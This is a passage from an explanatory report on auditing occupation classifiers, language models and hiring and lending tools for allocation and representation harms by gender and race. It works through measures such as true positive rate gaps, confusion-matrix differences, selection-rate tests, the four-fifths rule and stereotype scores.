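Whether deletion helps can also depend on the measure. In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023) gave everyone the same first name and pronouns. Their classifier then labelled more women as surgeons and recognised a larger share of the women who were surgeons, which narrowed the gap in true positive rates. But more of the women it labelled as surgeons were not surgeons, which widened the gap in predictive parity. Predictive parity compares how often the label is correct for the women and men who receive it. An audit of allocation harm should give priority to the true positive rate because, for the recruiting site, it describes what job seekers lose,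 while predictive parity describes what recruiters find.

### Repeated use

A gap can grow if each classifier's decisions determine who is available to the next. *Bias in Bios* simulated this with the recurrent network, keeping only the people the network identified correctly in one round as candidates for the next. The paper estimated how the gap depends on a gender's share of an occupation, recalculated the shares, and repeated this for ten rounds. The minority gender's share kept shrinking.

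If the classifier kept recognizing 54.5% of female surgeons and 71% of male surgeons, women's share of the profession would fall from 14.6% to 11.6% after one round, 9.2% after two and 4.4% after five. The share falls faster in the simulation because the gap between the two rates widens as women's share shrinks. The simulation illustrates compounding and is not a forecast, because it assumes that everyone the classifier misses leaves the profession and nobody new enters.

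Gender gaps can also widen when language models train on text that other models wrote, an increasingly common practice. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on real biographies, with equal numbers per occupation. They then had the model complete biographies from their opening words and trained it on the results, for five rounds. After each round, they tested it on real biographies by having it choose between the true occupation and a related one, such as nurse or physician. A summary score of the gender gaps rose from 13.2 to 19.4, while accuracy fell only from 80% to 77%.

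The increase was less steady when the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples. The score peaked at 18.8 in the second round and had fallen back to 13.5 by the fifth, when accuracy had dropped to 72%. The experiment is evidence that a model's own output can strengthen its gender associations, at least in a very small model, but not that the gaps always keep growing.

### Paralegals labelled as attorneys

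Maity and colleagues used the same dataset to study a rare occupation that resembles a common one. On their BERT and SimCSE vectors, they trained a classifier head that gave women and men equal total weight within each occupation. The classifier did worse on paralegals than on any other occupation:

| Paralegals | Labelled "paralegal" | Labelled "attorney" | Given another label |
|---|---|---|---|
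| Women | 14% | 66% | 20% |
| Men | 11% | 61% | 28% |

The gender gap for paralegals is three points, compared with 16.5 for surgeons in the 2019 test. An auditor who ranked occupations by gender gap would put paralegals near the bottom, even though the classifier misses about 86% of them. The equal weighting may have contributed to the small gap, because it removes most of the advantage of using a different ratio of attorneys to paralegals for each gender.

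Based on the counts in *Balancing the Scales*, a quarter of the dataset would contain about 375 women and 67 men who are paralegals. At these rates, the classifier would find about 60 of the 442 and label 288 as attorneys. A recruiter who used it to search for paralegals would miss about 322 women and 60 men. Women make up 84% of the people missed, although the classifier finds a slightly larger share of the women than of the men. This supports a claim of allocation harm even under the narrower, group-based definition.

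The rate is close to the one in the bell-curve example for two similar occupations at the dataset's ratio of attorneys to paralegals, so frequency and similarity together could explain it. Maity and colleagues report the same problem for interior designers, whom the classifier often labels as architects. The dataset has about seven architects for every interior designer.

### Equal accuracy with different errors

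Two groups can have the same true positive rate and still receive different wrong labels. To detect this, Maity and colleagues subtract the men's confusion matrix from the women's. They call each entry the gender allocation harm, or GAH, for true occupation $l$ and predicted occupation $m$:

$$GAH(l,m) = P(\hat{y}=m \mid y=l,\ \text{woman}) - P(\hat{y}=m \mid y=l,\ \text{man})$$

Here $y$ is the true label and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted one. When $m = l$, the entry is the ordinary gender gap. The other entries are positive for errors that are more common for women and negative for errors that are more common for men. Each row sums to zero because everyone receives some label.

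Here is a made-up example for surgeons:

| True surgeons | "Surgeon" | "Dentist" | "Physician" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 75% | 12% | 6% | 7% |
| Men | 75% | 3% | 15% | 7% |
| GAH | 0 | +9 | −9 | 0 |

An audit that compared only true positive rates would find no difference between men and women. But a hospital searching for physicians would still find 15% of the men and only 6% of the women, so the women labelled as dentists are harmed more.

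Maity and colleagues found this pattern in their classifier, which recognised women and men who were surgeons at similar rates but tended to mistake the women for dentists and the men for physicians. They regard this as an allocation harm that also reinforces gender stereotypes. The stereotype is not obvious, though, because women make up 51% of the dataset's physicians and only 36% of its dentists. A classifier that simply followed those shares would be more likely to mistake women surgeons for physicians. Women and men might also differ in their specialisms or in how they describe their work. An auditor who finds such a pattern should read some of the mislabelled biographies before explaining it.

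The pattern also depends on the classifier. In the 2019 swap tests, the bag-of-words classifier mislabeled women surgeons as "professor" and "physician". A finding about one model's errors may therefore not apply to the model that replaces it.

The classifier recognised female and male DJs at very different rates, and it mislabelled female DJs as composers much more often than male DJs. There were also large gaps for rappers and models. In all three occupations, one gender accounts for at least 80% of the biographies.

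GAH doesn't replace the earlier steps. For paralegals, GAH is +3 points for the label "paralegal" and +5 for "attorney", which looks harmless. Only the original confusion matrix shows that the classifier labelled most paralegals of either gender as attorneys.

### Small samples

Auditors most need data on rare occupations, but that is where they have the least. If the classifier found 7 of the 67 men who are paralegals, the true share of male paralegals it finds could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 20%. The measured gap between the genders is three points, but the true gap could then be anywhere from about 5 points in men's favour to 11 in women's. The data therefore can't show that the classifier treats the two genders alike, though they do show that it misses most paralegals, because that finding uses all 442 of them.

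Jourdan and colleagues measured how unstable such gaps are. They drew 50 samples at each of four sizes, from 10,000 to 120,000 biographies, and trained a separate model on each sample. With 10,000 or 20,000 biographies, most models recognised male surgeons more often than female surgeons, but some showed the opposite. A sample of 10,000 contained 51 female surgeons, of whom about 15 would be in the test set. When the researchers extended the comparison to all 28 occupations, they had to drop 15, including paralegals, because at least one sample had no predictions for one of the genders.

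They recommend group parity for small samples because it varied least. Group parity compares the share of all women whom the classifier labels as surgeons with the share of all men. Going by the counts in *Balancing the Scales*, a classifier that made no errors would fail this test, because it would label 1.1% of women and 5.3% of men as surgeons. For an audit of allocation harm, it is better to keep the true positive rate and report its margin of error, or to collect more test biographies from the rare occupations.

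A shortage of examples also affects the models an auditor tests. The dataset's training split has only 88 female rappers and 173 male paralegals, according to *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (2022). Two models trained the same way on different samples could treat these groups quite differently, so a developer who plans to retrain a model should test several versions.

Testing a full confusion matrix makes chance findings even more likely. With 28 occupations there are 756 kinds of error, and an auditor who tested each for a gender difference could expect dozens of false alarms. The auditor can reduce this risk by naming a few related pairs in advance, such as surgeon and dentist, or by confirming a surprising pattern on new data.

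### Doubtful labels

The church administrator is an extreme case, but many people have more than one accurate label. A surgeon who teaches at a university might be labelled a professor in one biography and a surgeon in another, depending on the opening sentence. The dataset also has a single class for all kinds of professor. When the classifier labels such a surgeon "professor", the surgeon may lose little, or may not appear when hospitals search for surgeons.

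An auditor can read a random sample of the errors for each important pair of occupations and mark those where the predicted label is also reasonable. The auditor should do this separately for each group. If women surgeons' biographies mention teaching more often than men's, part of the measured gap reflects ambiguity in the labels, though recruiters who search for surgeons would still miss the misclassified women.

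### Averages over occupations

Gaps in opposite directions cancel out when averaged across occupations. If women's true positive rate is 20 points lower than men's in one occupation and 20 points higher in another, the average gap is zero. Researchers therefore often use the root mean square, which squares the gaps, averages the squares and takes the square root. In this example, the root mean square is 20 points.

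*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters. The language model Llama-3.1 labelled 72.4% of the biographies in a small version of the dataset correctly. The overall gap between women and men was 6 points, but the root mean square of the gaps across occupations was 28.5 points. One technique for reducing bias improved both overall figures, raising accuracy to 77.1% and lowering the overall gap slightly to 5.7 points, but the root mean square rose to 30.4 points.

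The root mean square has its own weakness, because chance differences add to it and never cancel out. If the test set has ten women and ten men in an occupation, and the true rate is 50% for both, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 22 points. Some of the 28.5 points may be noise from a small test set. For comparison, *What's in a Name?* (2019) reports 17.3 points for a different classifier trained on the same kind of biographies. The paper also gives the largest gap in any occupation and measures gaps by race, which most later work on the dataset leaves out.

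However, an auditor could not detect the paralegals' problem from any summary of gender gaps, so they also need a list of true positive rates by occupation, starting with the lowest.

### Results for language models

The gender pattern also appears when a language model chooses the occupation, rather than a classifier trained for the task. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) reports that a model identified people's occupations more accurately when their first names matched the gender stereotype of the job.

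*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) tested 16 small open models on 30,000 of the biographies. It measures the gap between the occupations a model predicts for women and those it predicts for men, where 0% means the same mix of labels and 100% means no overlap. SmolLM2-1.7B had a gap of 13.3% and Qwen2.5-0.5B had one of 28.3%, but the lower gap is not evidence that SmolLM2-1.7B treats women and men equally well. Women and men in the dataset have different occupations, so a perfect classifier would have a gap of about 23%, by the counts in *Balancing the Scales*. SmolLM2-1.7B falls below that while getting only 28.7% of the labels right, compared with 47.1% for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

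*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) examines GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model that outsiders can query but not inspect. The paper uses AUC to measure how well the model ranks each occupation's members above everyone else, and reports an AUC gap between genders of about 0.02 to 0.045.

They mainly aimed to reduce the number of queries such audits need. Their method trains two small models that both fit the answers collected so far, one with the largest possible gap and one with the smallest. It then queries GPT-4.1-mini on the biographies where the two models' predictions differ most, and repeats this until the range between their gaps is narrow. The method needed about 340 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02 on average, while ordinary sampling balanced across groups needed about 1,750. That margin is still as large as the lower estimate of the gap.

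AUC also does not measure the error that matters most to paralegals. A model could rate a paralegal as more likely to be a paralegal than nearly everyone else in the dataset and still label her an attorney. Hartmann and colleagues warn that such measures are only proxies for harm and recommend combining them with evidence from the people affected.

None of these studies tests one of the strongest current models. The dataset might also overstate such a model's accuracy, because the biographies come from Common Crawl, which is often used as training data, and the model may have been trained on the opening sentences that the researchers deleted. An auditor of a new model should therefore include recent biographies that are unlikely to be in its training data, with enough paralegals to measure their true positive rate.

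## Measuring allocation harm when scores decide who is selected

A wrong label does not affect who gets a job until someone acts on it. A mislabelled paralegal loses nothing if no firm is hiring, and a correctly labelled one can still miss out if the site ranks her fortieth and the recruiter reads only ten biographies. Cyberey, Ji and Evans point out in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (2024) that the four papers Blodgett and colleagues found that address allocation harm, including *Bias in Bios*, all studied occupation labels in a set-up removed from real hiring.

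Predictions and decisions differ mainly because places are limited. An employer who can interview only two candidates might choose the two with the highest scores, which is a top-$k$ choice with $k = 2$. Whether a candidate gets an interview then depends on everyone else's score as well as her own.

### Two gaps in a top-k choice

Let $\phi(A,k)$ be the share of group $A$'s candidates who get one of the $k$ places, and $\psi(A,k)$ the share of its *qualified* candidates who do. Two gaps compare group $A$ with group $B$:

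$$\Delta DP = \phi(A,k) - \phi(B,k) \qquad\qquad \Delta EO = \psi(A,k) - \psi(B,k)$$

The first measure is the selection-rate gap, which is zero under demographic parity, when both groups have the same chance of being selected. The second is the gap in true positive rates, counting qualified people who are selected instead of those correctly labelled. It is zero under equal opportunity, when qualified members of both groups have the same chance of being selected.

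Suppose ten people apply for two places and a model scores them out of 100:

| Group | Scores | Average | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 99, 98, 97, 96, 50 | 88 | 2 |
| Women | 95, 94, 93, 92, 66 | 88 | 0 |

The averages are identical, but both places go to men, so the selection-rate gap is 40 percentage points. The man who scored 50 lowers the men's average without affecting who gets the places. If the qualified candidates are the men with 99 and 96 and the women with 95 and 94, half of the qualified men get a place and none of the qualified women do, a gap of 50 percentage points.

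The selection-rate gap also depends on the number of places. With four places, the men would get all of them and the gap would be 80 points. With eight, each group would get four and the gap would disappear. An auditor therefore needs to know how many places there usually are.

### How well common measures predict selections

Cyberey and colleagues tested whether bias measures predict these gaps, using ten language models and two tasks. In the first task, a model read a résumé and answered whether the candidate was a good fit for one of four jobs. The score was its probability of answering "yes." GPT-3.5 had written six résumés for each job, for candidates with strong, medium and weak prospects. The researchers added names that suggested a gender and one of four racial or ethnic groups. In the second task, the models graded English essays by native speakers and by learners from ten Asian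 countries and territories.

They then simulated 1,800 rounds of selection for the résumés. In each round, they drew one candidate from each of the eight groups and selected the highest scorers. For the essays, they ran 1,200 rounds with pools of ten. For each model, group, and job or essay topic, they compared the gap in selections with what each bias measure had indicated.

The usual measure is the difference between two groups' average scores. The researchers proposed the rank-biserial correlation instead, which uses only the order of the scores. It compares every candidate in one group with every candidate in the other. The result is the share of pairs in which the first group's candidate scores higher, minus the share in which the second group's does. In the example above, the man scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs and the woman in 5, so the result is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ in the men's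 favour, although the averages are equal.

The table shows how closely each measure tracked the simulated gaps, where 1 is a perfect correlation:

| Measure | Résumés: selection rate | Résumés: qualified only | Essays: selection rate | Essays: qualified only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Rank-biserial | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

For résumés, the average score gap was nearly useless, and it hardly improved when the number of places rose from one to five. An auditor who used it to choose between models would often have picked one of the more biased ones. The gap also understated the disadvantage to white women.

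The likely reason is that the résumé scores were strongly skewed, with most bunched near the top and a long tail of low ones. The tail affects the average, but selection depends on small differences at the top. The average did much better on the essay scores, which were more symmetric. The researchers offer the skew as a possible explanation and did not test it separately.

Rank-biserial correlation can mislead too, because it counts every pair of candidates from the two groups, not just those near the cut-off. Suppose there are two places, and the men score 90, 85, 60, 58 and 57 while the women score 72, 71, 70, 69 and 68. The woman scores higher in 15 of the 25 pairs, which gives a correlation of 0.2 in the women's favour, yet both places go to men. An auditor who knows the number of places should simulate the selections, and use rank-biserial correlation only when that number is unknown.

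The ten models, which include Llama 2, Llama 3 and the first Gemma, are small or old, so we can learn little about current systems from their biases. But the problem with averages comes from arithmetic, so it would affect any model whose scores are close together. Newer models' scores can be even closer. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), most models shortlisted every candidate when the number of places was unlimited, which left no disparity to measure. Scores for minority and Anglo candidates differed systematically by less than 0.13 points out of 100. *Beyond the Name* also checked who would come first, but the estimates were too imprecise to show whether any group had an advantage.

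### Recent audits of hiring and lending

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models on pairs of applications for real entry-level job postings. The applications in each pair were identical except for a name typical of Black or White Americans. Each model received 24,024 pairs and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, answered "yes" for White names 2.12 percentage points more often. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Most later models also favoured women, while GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

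This design isolates the effect of a name very well, but it considers each applicant alone and doesn't limit the number of interviews. If a model recommends 500 people and the employer can interview only five, something other than the model's recommendation determines who gets an interview. The result can also change with the form of the question. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) had models compare equally qualified candidates. For software engineering jobs, the models selected White applicants more often than Black applicants when they could decline to choose, but not when they had to pick someone.

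The largest study of real decisions is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues. It covers about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The applicants played online games, and software from the vendor pymetrics recommended those who scored above a threshold. Employers typically rejected the rest.

The researchers applied the test that US regulators use for adverse impact. It has two parts. First, divide a group's selection rate $s_g$ by the rate $s_{\max}$ of the most selected group. The result, the impact ratio, must be below 0.8, which is why people call this the four-fifths rule. Second, the difference must be too large to put down to chance, meaning that $z$ is at least 1.96:

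$$z = \frac{s_{\max} - s_g}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma^2 = q\,(1-q)\,\frac{n_g + n_{\max}}{n_g\, n_{\max}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the typical size of a chance difference, $n_g$ and $n_{\max}$ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and $q$ is the selection rate for both together. If an employer selects 56 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.71 and $z$ is 2.26, so the employer fails. If it selects 28 of 50 men and 20 of 50 women, the ratio is the same but $z$ is only 1.60. Even the ten-candidate example, in which no woman got a place, gives a $z$ of 1.58. An auditor of a small employer therefore has to combine many hiring rounds for the same job.

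Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio, between the Black and White rates, is 0.90, so the vendor passes. But when the researchers tested each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and these positions received about 26% of all Black applications. Adverse impact against Asian applicants appeared in 5.3% of positions, which received about 15% of all Asian applications. If those positions had recommended both groups at the rate of the most selected group, about 11,500 more Black and 29,300 more Asian applications would have gone forward.

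Pooling applicants across positions hides such disparities because those in opposite directions cancel out, just as gender gaps do when averaged over occupations. The researchers probably underestimate the problem, since about 60% of applicants had no recorded race and the analysis excluded positions with too few applicants whose race was recorded.

They also found that 4% of the people who applied to ten positions received no recommendations, more than chance would produce. An audit of one employer couldn't detect this, because the harm comes from many employers relying on the same vendor.

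Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) argue in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* that ratios of approval rates can mislead because groups may differ in creditworthiness. They instead compared a US online platform's returns across groups, using 79,251 loans it made in 2019. If a lender prices risk accurately, its loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women paid too much for their level of risk. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for the other racial and ethnic groups, so their terms were relatively favourable. The researchers rebuilt the risk model from the lender's own data and found that it overestimated women's risk and underestimated that of Black borrowers, consistent with the differences in returns.

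This test comes closer to showing whether a disparity is unfair, but it only covers people who received a loan. The researchers acknowledge that a lender would pass if it turned away minority applicants at random and then priced the remaining loans fairly. They also had to infer race and gender, largely from names. Someone auditing approvals still needs selection rates and evidence about which rejected applicants would have repaid.

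### What the law currently asks for

The four-fifths rule comes from US federal guidelines of 1978 and is a benchmark that does not settle whether a selection process is legal. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The guidelines appear to remain in place as of early December 2026. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has given up cases based on disparate impact. In such cases, a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a group without any proven intent.

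Private plaintiffs can still bring such claims. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that the software company's screening tools disadvantage Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. The judge rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claim proceed, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026). The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate. It will hear arguments on 9 March 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action.

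New York City's Local Law 144 requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day per violation (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Compliance looks weak. In a 2024 study cited in *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), only 5% of covered employers had posted an audit, and 96% of the published audits reported passing ratios. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's guidance doesn't address the difference between pooled ratios and ratios for single positions, so a vendor like pymetrics could pass with its overall figures.

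The European Union has no numerical equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Its AI Act classifies hiring software as high-risk and requires risk management and human oversight, but Galdón-Clavell reports that the compliance deadline has moved to 2 December 2027.

Meeting the legal four-fifths ratio is only a minimum, because the test ignores who was qualified. An auditor should also report the equal-opportunity gap for each position.

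### When a person makes the final choice

Reviewers can reduce a disparity in the scores or add to it. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research on hiring with fewer applications, in which recruiters shortlisted 18% to 31% of the candidates the software ranked in the bottom half. In such a process, simulating a strict top-$k$ choice would give the wrong gap in selection rates.

Galdón-Clavell audited a mixed process of this kind at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. An analyst there enters search terms into a commercial platform, reviews the profiles it returns and sends a shortlist to the employer. The data include about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from 2017 to 2022. Women and men did equally well overall, but for mid-salary jobs women were shortlisted at 0.79 times the rate of men. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's workforce, but none appeared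 in the data, so comparing shortlisting rates could not have revealed their exclusion.

The audit couldn't establish how much of this came from the software. Nobody had recorded which profiles the search left out or why analysts chose some candidates over others, and the agency did not systematically collect employers' final decisions. The vendor had not disclosed how the software matched or ranked people. Gender was missing from 24% of the records.

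Missing records are also a problem in the Workday case. Strydom's *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (2026) explains that the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data because the data belong to the employers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday now argues that the plaintiffs' expert had no data on age, and that there is no evidence its tools scored most of the more than 15,000 people who joined the age claim. These are one side's arguments, but an auditor without those records would face the same objections.

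An auditor should ask the employer, and not only the vendor, for:

- every application for each position, including those that a search or filter left out
- each applicant's score and rank, the software version, the features and filters in use, and the number of places
- what the reviewer saw and decided, with reasons, and who then got an interview and an offer
- self-reported gender, race and age where the law allows, and how many applicants gave none
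- an independent judgement of who was qualified, for a random sample that includes rejected applicants.

Even complete records won't show what reviewers would have done without the scores. To find out, the employer could hide the scores for a random selection of vacancies and compare who gets interviews with and without them.

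## Measuring representation harm in outputs, learned features and people's reactions

Researchers can use hiring records to find out who was denied an interview, but a tag can lower a group's standing without affecting any hiring decision. They measure this representation harm by examining a system's outputs, the learned vectors behind them, or the reactions of people who see the outputs. These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same system.

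### Four ways to test outputs

*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* sorts the published tests of image-tagging software into five approaches. Four of them don't require access to the model's internals. Applied to occupation tags, they look like this:

- An incidence test looks for tags, or pairings of tags and pictures, that the auditor has judged unacceptable in advance. The auditor might check whether the available tags include "lady doctor".
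- A distribution test compares how often different groups get a tag, for example whether pictures of men get profession tags more often than pictures of women.
- A performance test compares accuracy, for example how reliably the software applies "doctor" to men and to women who are doctors.
- A perturbation test varies one aspect of a picture and checks whether the tags change. The auditor could use similarly composed photographs of chief executives of different genders.

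These tests can give different results. Suppose the software correctly tags the profession of 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and tags the other women "smile" or "long hair", also correctly. An incidence test would show no forbidden tags, and a count of wrong tags would also be zero, but a distribution test would show a 20-point gap between men and women in profession tags.

Each approach also requires a judgement that can't be derived from the data. For an incidence test, someone has to list the unacceptable tags, and according to the paper, probably no one could list them all. A distribution test needs a reference, and if that is the training data, software that exactly reproduces a skewed dataset will pass. For a perturbation test, someone has to decide which differences should be irrelevant, though these tests are also good at ruling out innocent explanations. For example, if a gap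 between groups shrinks once the auditor removes pictures of partly hidden faces, the hidden faces probably caused much of it.

The paper's main finding is that each approach can measure all four types of representation harm (reifying, stereotyping, demeaning and erasing a group). Lower accuracy on women for the tag "doctor" suggests stereotyping, while lower accuracy on Black people for the tag "human" is demeaning. Lower accuracy on household objects from poorer countries erases the people who use them. A perfect score is the worrying result for reification, because software that seems to get everyone's gender right from a photograph treats gender as something visible. An auditor therefore has to decide which harm to measure before choosing a test, and the paper recommends using several tests for each harm.

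Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, applied this advice to captioning software. Some of their techniques deliberately overcount to give an upper limit on the harm, while others give figures that can be taken at face value. An auditor should state which kind each figure is. They also compared people's labels for a picture, the vision model's labels, people's captions and the software's captions. If the vision model labelled a person but the software's caption left that person out, the vision model didn't cause the omission.

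People who know a culture can find harms that an auditor would not think to list. In *Going PLACES* (2026), local participants looked for failures in generated images, and most often found that the model couldn't correctly draw culturally significant objects. One participant from Karnataka, in southern India, noticed that asking for a bride in an Indian marriage produced only North Indian ceremonies.

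### Stereotype scores for language models

Many recent tests of language models compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences. In *The Missing Minimal Pair*, Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) show that this comparison can indicate the wrong direction of bias. They measured the probability Llama-3.1-8B assigned to each of two endings after "Boys" and after "Girls". The scores are average log-probabilities, so numbers closer to zero mean a likelier ending.

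| Group | "good at math" | "bad at math" |
|---|---|---|
| Boys | −3.15 | −3.26 |
| Girls | −2.82 | −2.78 |

Going by the first column, the model associates girls with being good at maths. Going by the second, it associates girls with being bad at maths. Across nine model configurations and four languages, 17% to 30% of stereotypes produced contradictions like this. A likely reason is that the model finds both endings likelier after "Girls", whatever they mean. Subtracting one gap from the other removes that general preference:

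$$(-3.15 + 2.82) - (-3.26 + 2.78) = 0.15$$

The result is positive, so the model leans towards the familiar stereotype about boys, but only slightly. Stepanova and colleagues' second metric, mutual information, measures how much knowing the group helps to predict which ending the model favours. With two groups it ranges from 0 to 1 bit, and for these four numbers it is about 0.001 bits.

Even a score that looks like a measure of bias may measure something else. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) has models choose repeatedly between a stereotyped answer and its opposite. If a model picks the stereotyped answer $X$ times out of ten, its score is

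$$B = \frac{2\,|X-5|}{10}$$

A model scores 1 whether it always or never picks the stereotype. A model that chooses by coin toss scores about 0.25 on average. The paper states clearly that the score measures how concentrated the choices are, not social harm, but a reader who sees only a ranking of models could easily miss this.

*Contextual StereoSet* (2026) also does not claim that its score predicts allocation or representation harms in use. It found that models' choices shifted with details of the context, such as whether the year was 1990 or 2030. Someone auditing a recruiting site will usually learn more by running real biographies through the site's own classifier than from that score.

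### Stereotyping as a distortion of features

The fifth approach in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* examines the model's internals. One technique maps which parts of a picture most influenced a tag, which might reveal that the software relied on facial features when it tagged a person of colour "janitor". Another checks whether the model's vectors encode gender even though the software has no gender tags. Similarly, *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025) measures how close the vectors for women's and men's faces are to those for phrases such as "CEO".

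These techniques can detect an association but don't define stereotyping. *Fairness in representation* offers two mathematical definitions. Both compare people as they really are with the features a dataset records.

The first definition is stereotyping by exemplar, in which one member of a group stands for all of them. If $p$ is a person's true position and $c$ is the exemplar's, the recorded position is

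$$p_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha c$$

At $\alpha = 0$ there is no distortion, and at $\alpha = 1$ everyone in the group looks identical to the exemplar. The distortion can also affect only some features. Suppose three women attorneys score 9, 7 and 2 for courtroom experience, and the third is the exemplar. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the recorded scores are 5.5, 4.5 and 2. If a firm interviews everyone who scores above 6, two of the women qualify on their true scores but none on the recorded ones. Men's scores stay the same, so the distortion causes an allocation harm.

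The second definition, stereotyping by representativeness, comes from economists who study how people misjudge groups. A trait is representative of a group if it is more common there than elsewhere, even if it is rare in both. Let $\lambda(t)$ be the share of the group with trait $t$ divided by the share of everyone else with it. The perceived share is

$$P^{st}(t \mid G) = \frac{P(t \mid G)\,\lambda(t)^{\rho}}{\sum_s P(s \mid G)\,\lambda(s)^{\rho}}$$

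where $\rho$ is the strength of the stereotype. The legal occupations in *Bias in Bios* show how much this can distort. Among people who are either attorneys or paralegals, about 11% of the women and 1.3% of the men are paralegals, so $\lambda$ is about 8.2 for "paralegal" and 0.9 for "attorney". With $\rho = 1$, the perceived share of paralegals among the women rises from 11% to 52%. Someone with this distortion would think that most women in the two jobs are paralegals, when nearly nine in ten are attorneys.

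The paper uses synthetic data to test how both distortions affect later decisions. In one experiment, a simple classifier chose people for job interviews and favoured those who were good at maths. As the researchers strengthened the stereotype that Asian people are good at maths, the classifier selected more Asian candidates, while the results for everyone else stayed the same. If the number of interviews had been fixed, other candidates would have lost places. In a second experiment, the exemplar was the person with the worst outcome, and the predicted outcomes of the whole disadvantaged group fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose. A third experiment sorted people into clusters, and strong stereotyping made the clusters less accurate and less balanced between groups.

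These experiments show that stereotyped features can cause allocation harm, but not how often they do, because the researchers added the distortion themselves. Real data contains only the recorded positions, so nobody can observe $\alpha$ directly. The paper estimates it by assuming that the two groups were nearly alike before the distortion, so any real difference between them counts as stereotyping. The geometric model also uses a single exemplar that pulls equally on everyone, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has tested the model on human subjects.

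### The gender distance ratio

Maity and colleagues measured something different in their vectors for the *Bias in Bios* biographies. They took the less common gender $g$ in an occupation $l$ and asked whether its members' vectors lay closer to those of the same gender in another occupation $m$ or to those of the other gender $g'$ in their own. With $D$ as the average cosine distance between two groups, the ratio is

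$$GRH(l,m) = \frac{D(l_g,\,m_g)}{D(l_g,\,l_{g'})}$$

The ratio was 0.94 for women attorneys and paralegals, so women attorneys' vectors were on average 6% closer to women paralegals' than to men attorneys'. The ratio was also below 1 for other related pairs, including women surgeons and dentists (0.95), women architects and interior designers (0.95), men physicians and surgeons (0.96), and men nurses and dentists (0.97).

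These pairs look like familiar stereotypes, but a ratio slightly below 1 is weak evidence of stereotyping. One problem is that an average distance mixes two things. If every vector has length one, and $\mu_a$ is the average vector of group $a$, then

$$D(a,b) = \frac{D(a,a) + D(b,b)}{2} + \frac{\|\mu_a - \mu_b\|^2}{2}$$

The first term measures how varied the biographies are within each group, and the second how far apart the groups' centres are. A group of very varied biographies is therefore far from everything on average. Here is an invented example:

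| Pair | Variety within the groups | Separation of the centres | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women attorneys and women paralegals | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| Women attorneys and men attorneys | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The ratio is 0.94, as in the real data, but the centre of the women attorneys is much closer to the men attorneys than to the paralegals. The ratio is low only because men attorneys' biographies are more varied. An auditor can avoid this problem by comparing the centres directly.

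A large denominator might also explain why, in the paper's results, men who are models or teachers and women who are journalists had ratios below 1 for many occupations. All of the ratios for one of these groups share a denominator, so a large distance between men and women models, for example, would lower every ratio for men models. This explanation is simpler than a separate stereotype for each pair.

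Pronouns might also lower the ratio, even if the vectors contain no stereotype about either job, because two women's biographies both contain "she" while a woman's and a man's don't share a pronoun. To check whether the vectors record pronouns, the auditor could replace the gender words with neutral ones and recalculate. The auditor could also calculate the ratio for men attorneys. If their vectors are also closer to men paralegals' than to women attorneys', the effect isn't specific to women.

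There is no balanced baseline either, because *Bias in Bios* is too uneven to build one. Scarcity probably doesn't explain the attorneys' result. *Balancing the Scales* counts about 12,400 women among the dataset's attorneys, which is 38% of them and seven times the number of paralegals of both genders. Scarcity is more likely to explain the result for women surgeons, who make up 15% of their occupation. A developer could test this by retraining on equal numbers of men and women surgeons to see whether the ratio rises.

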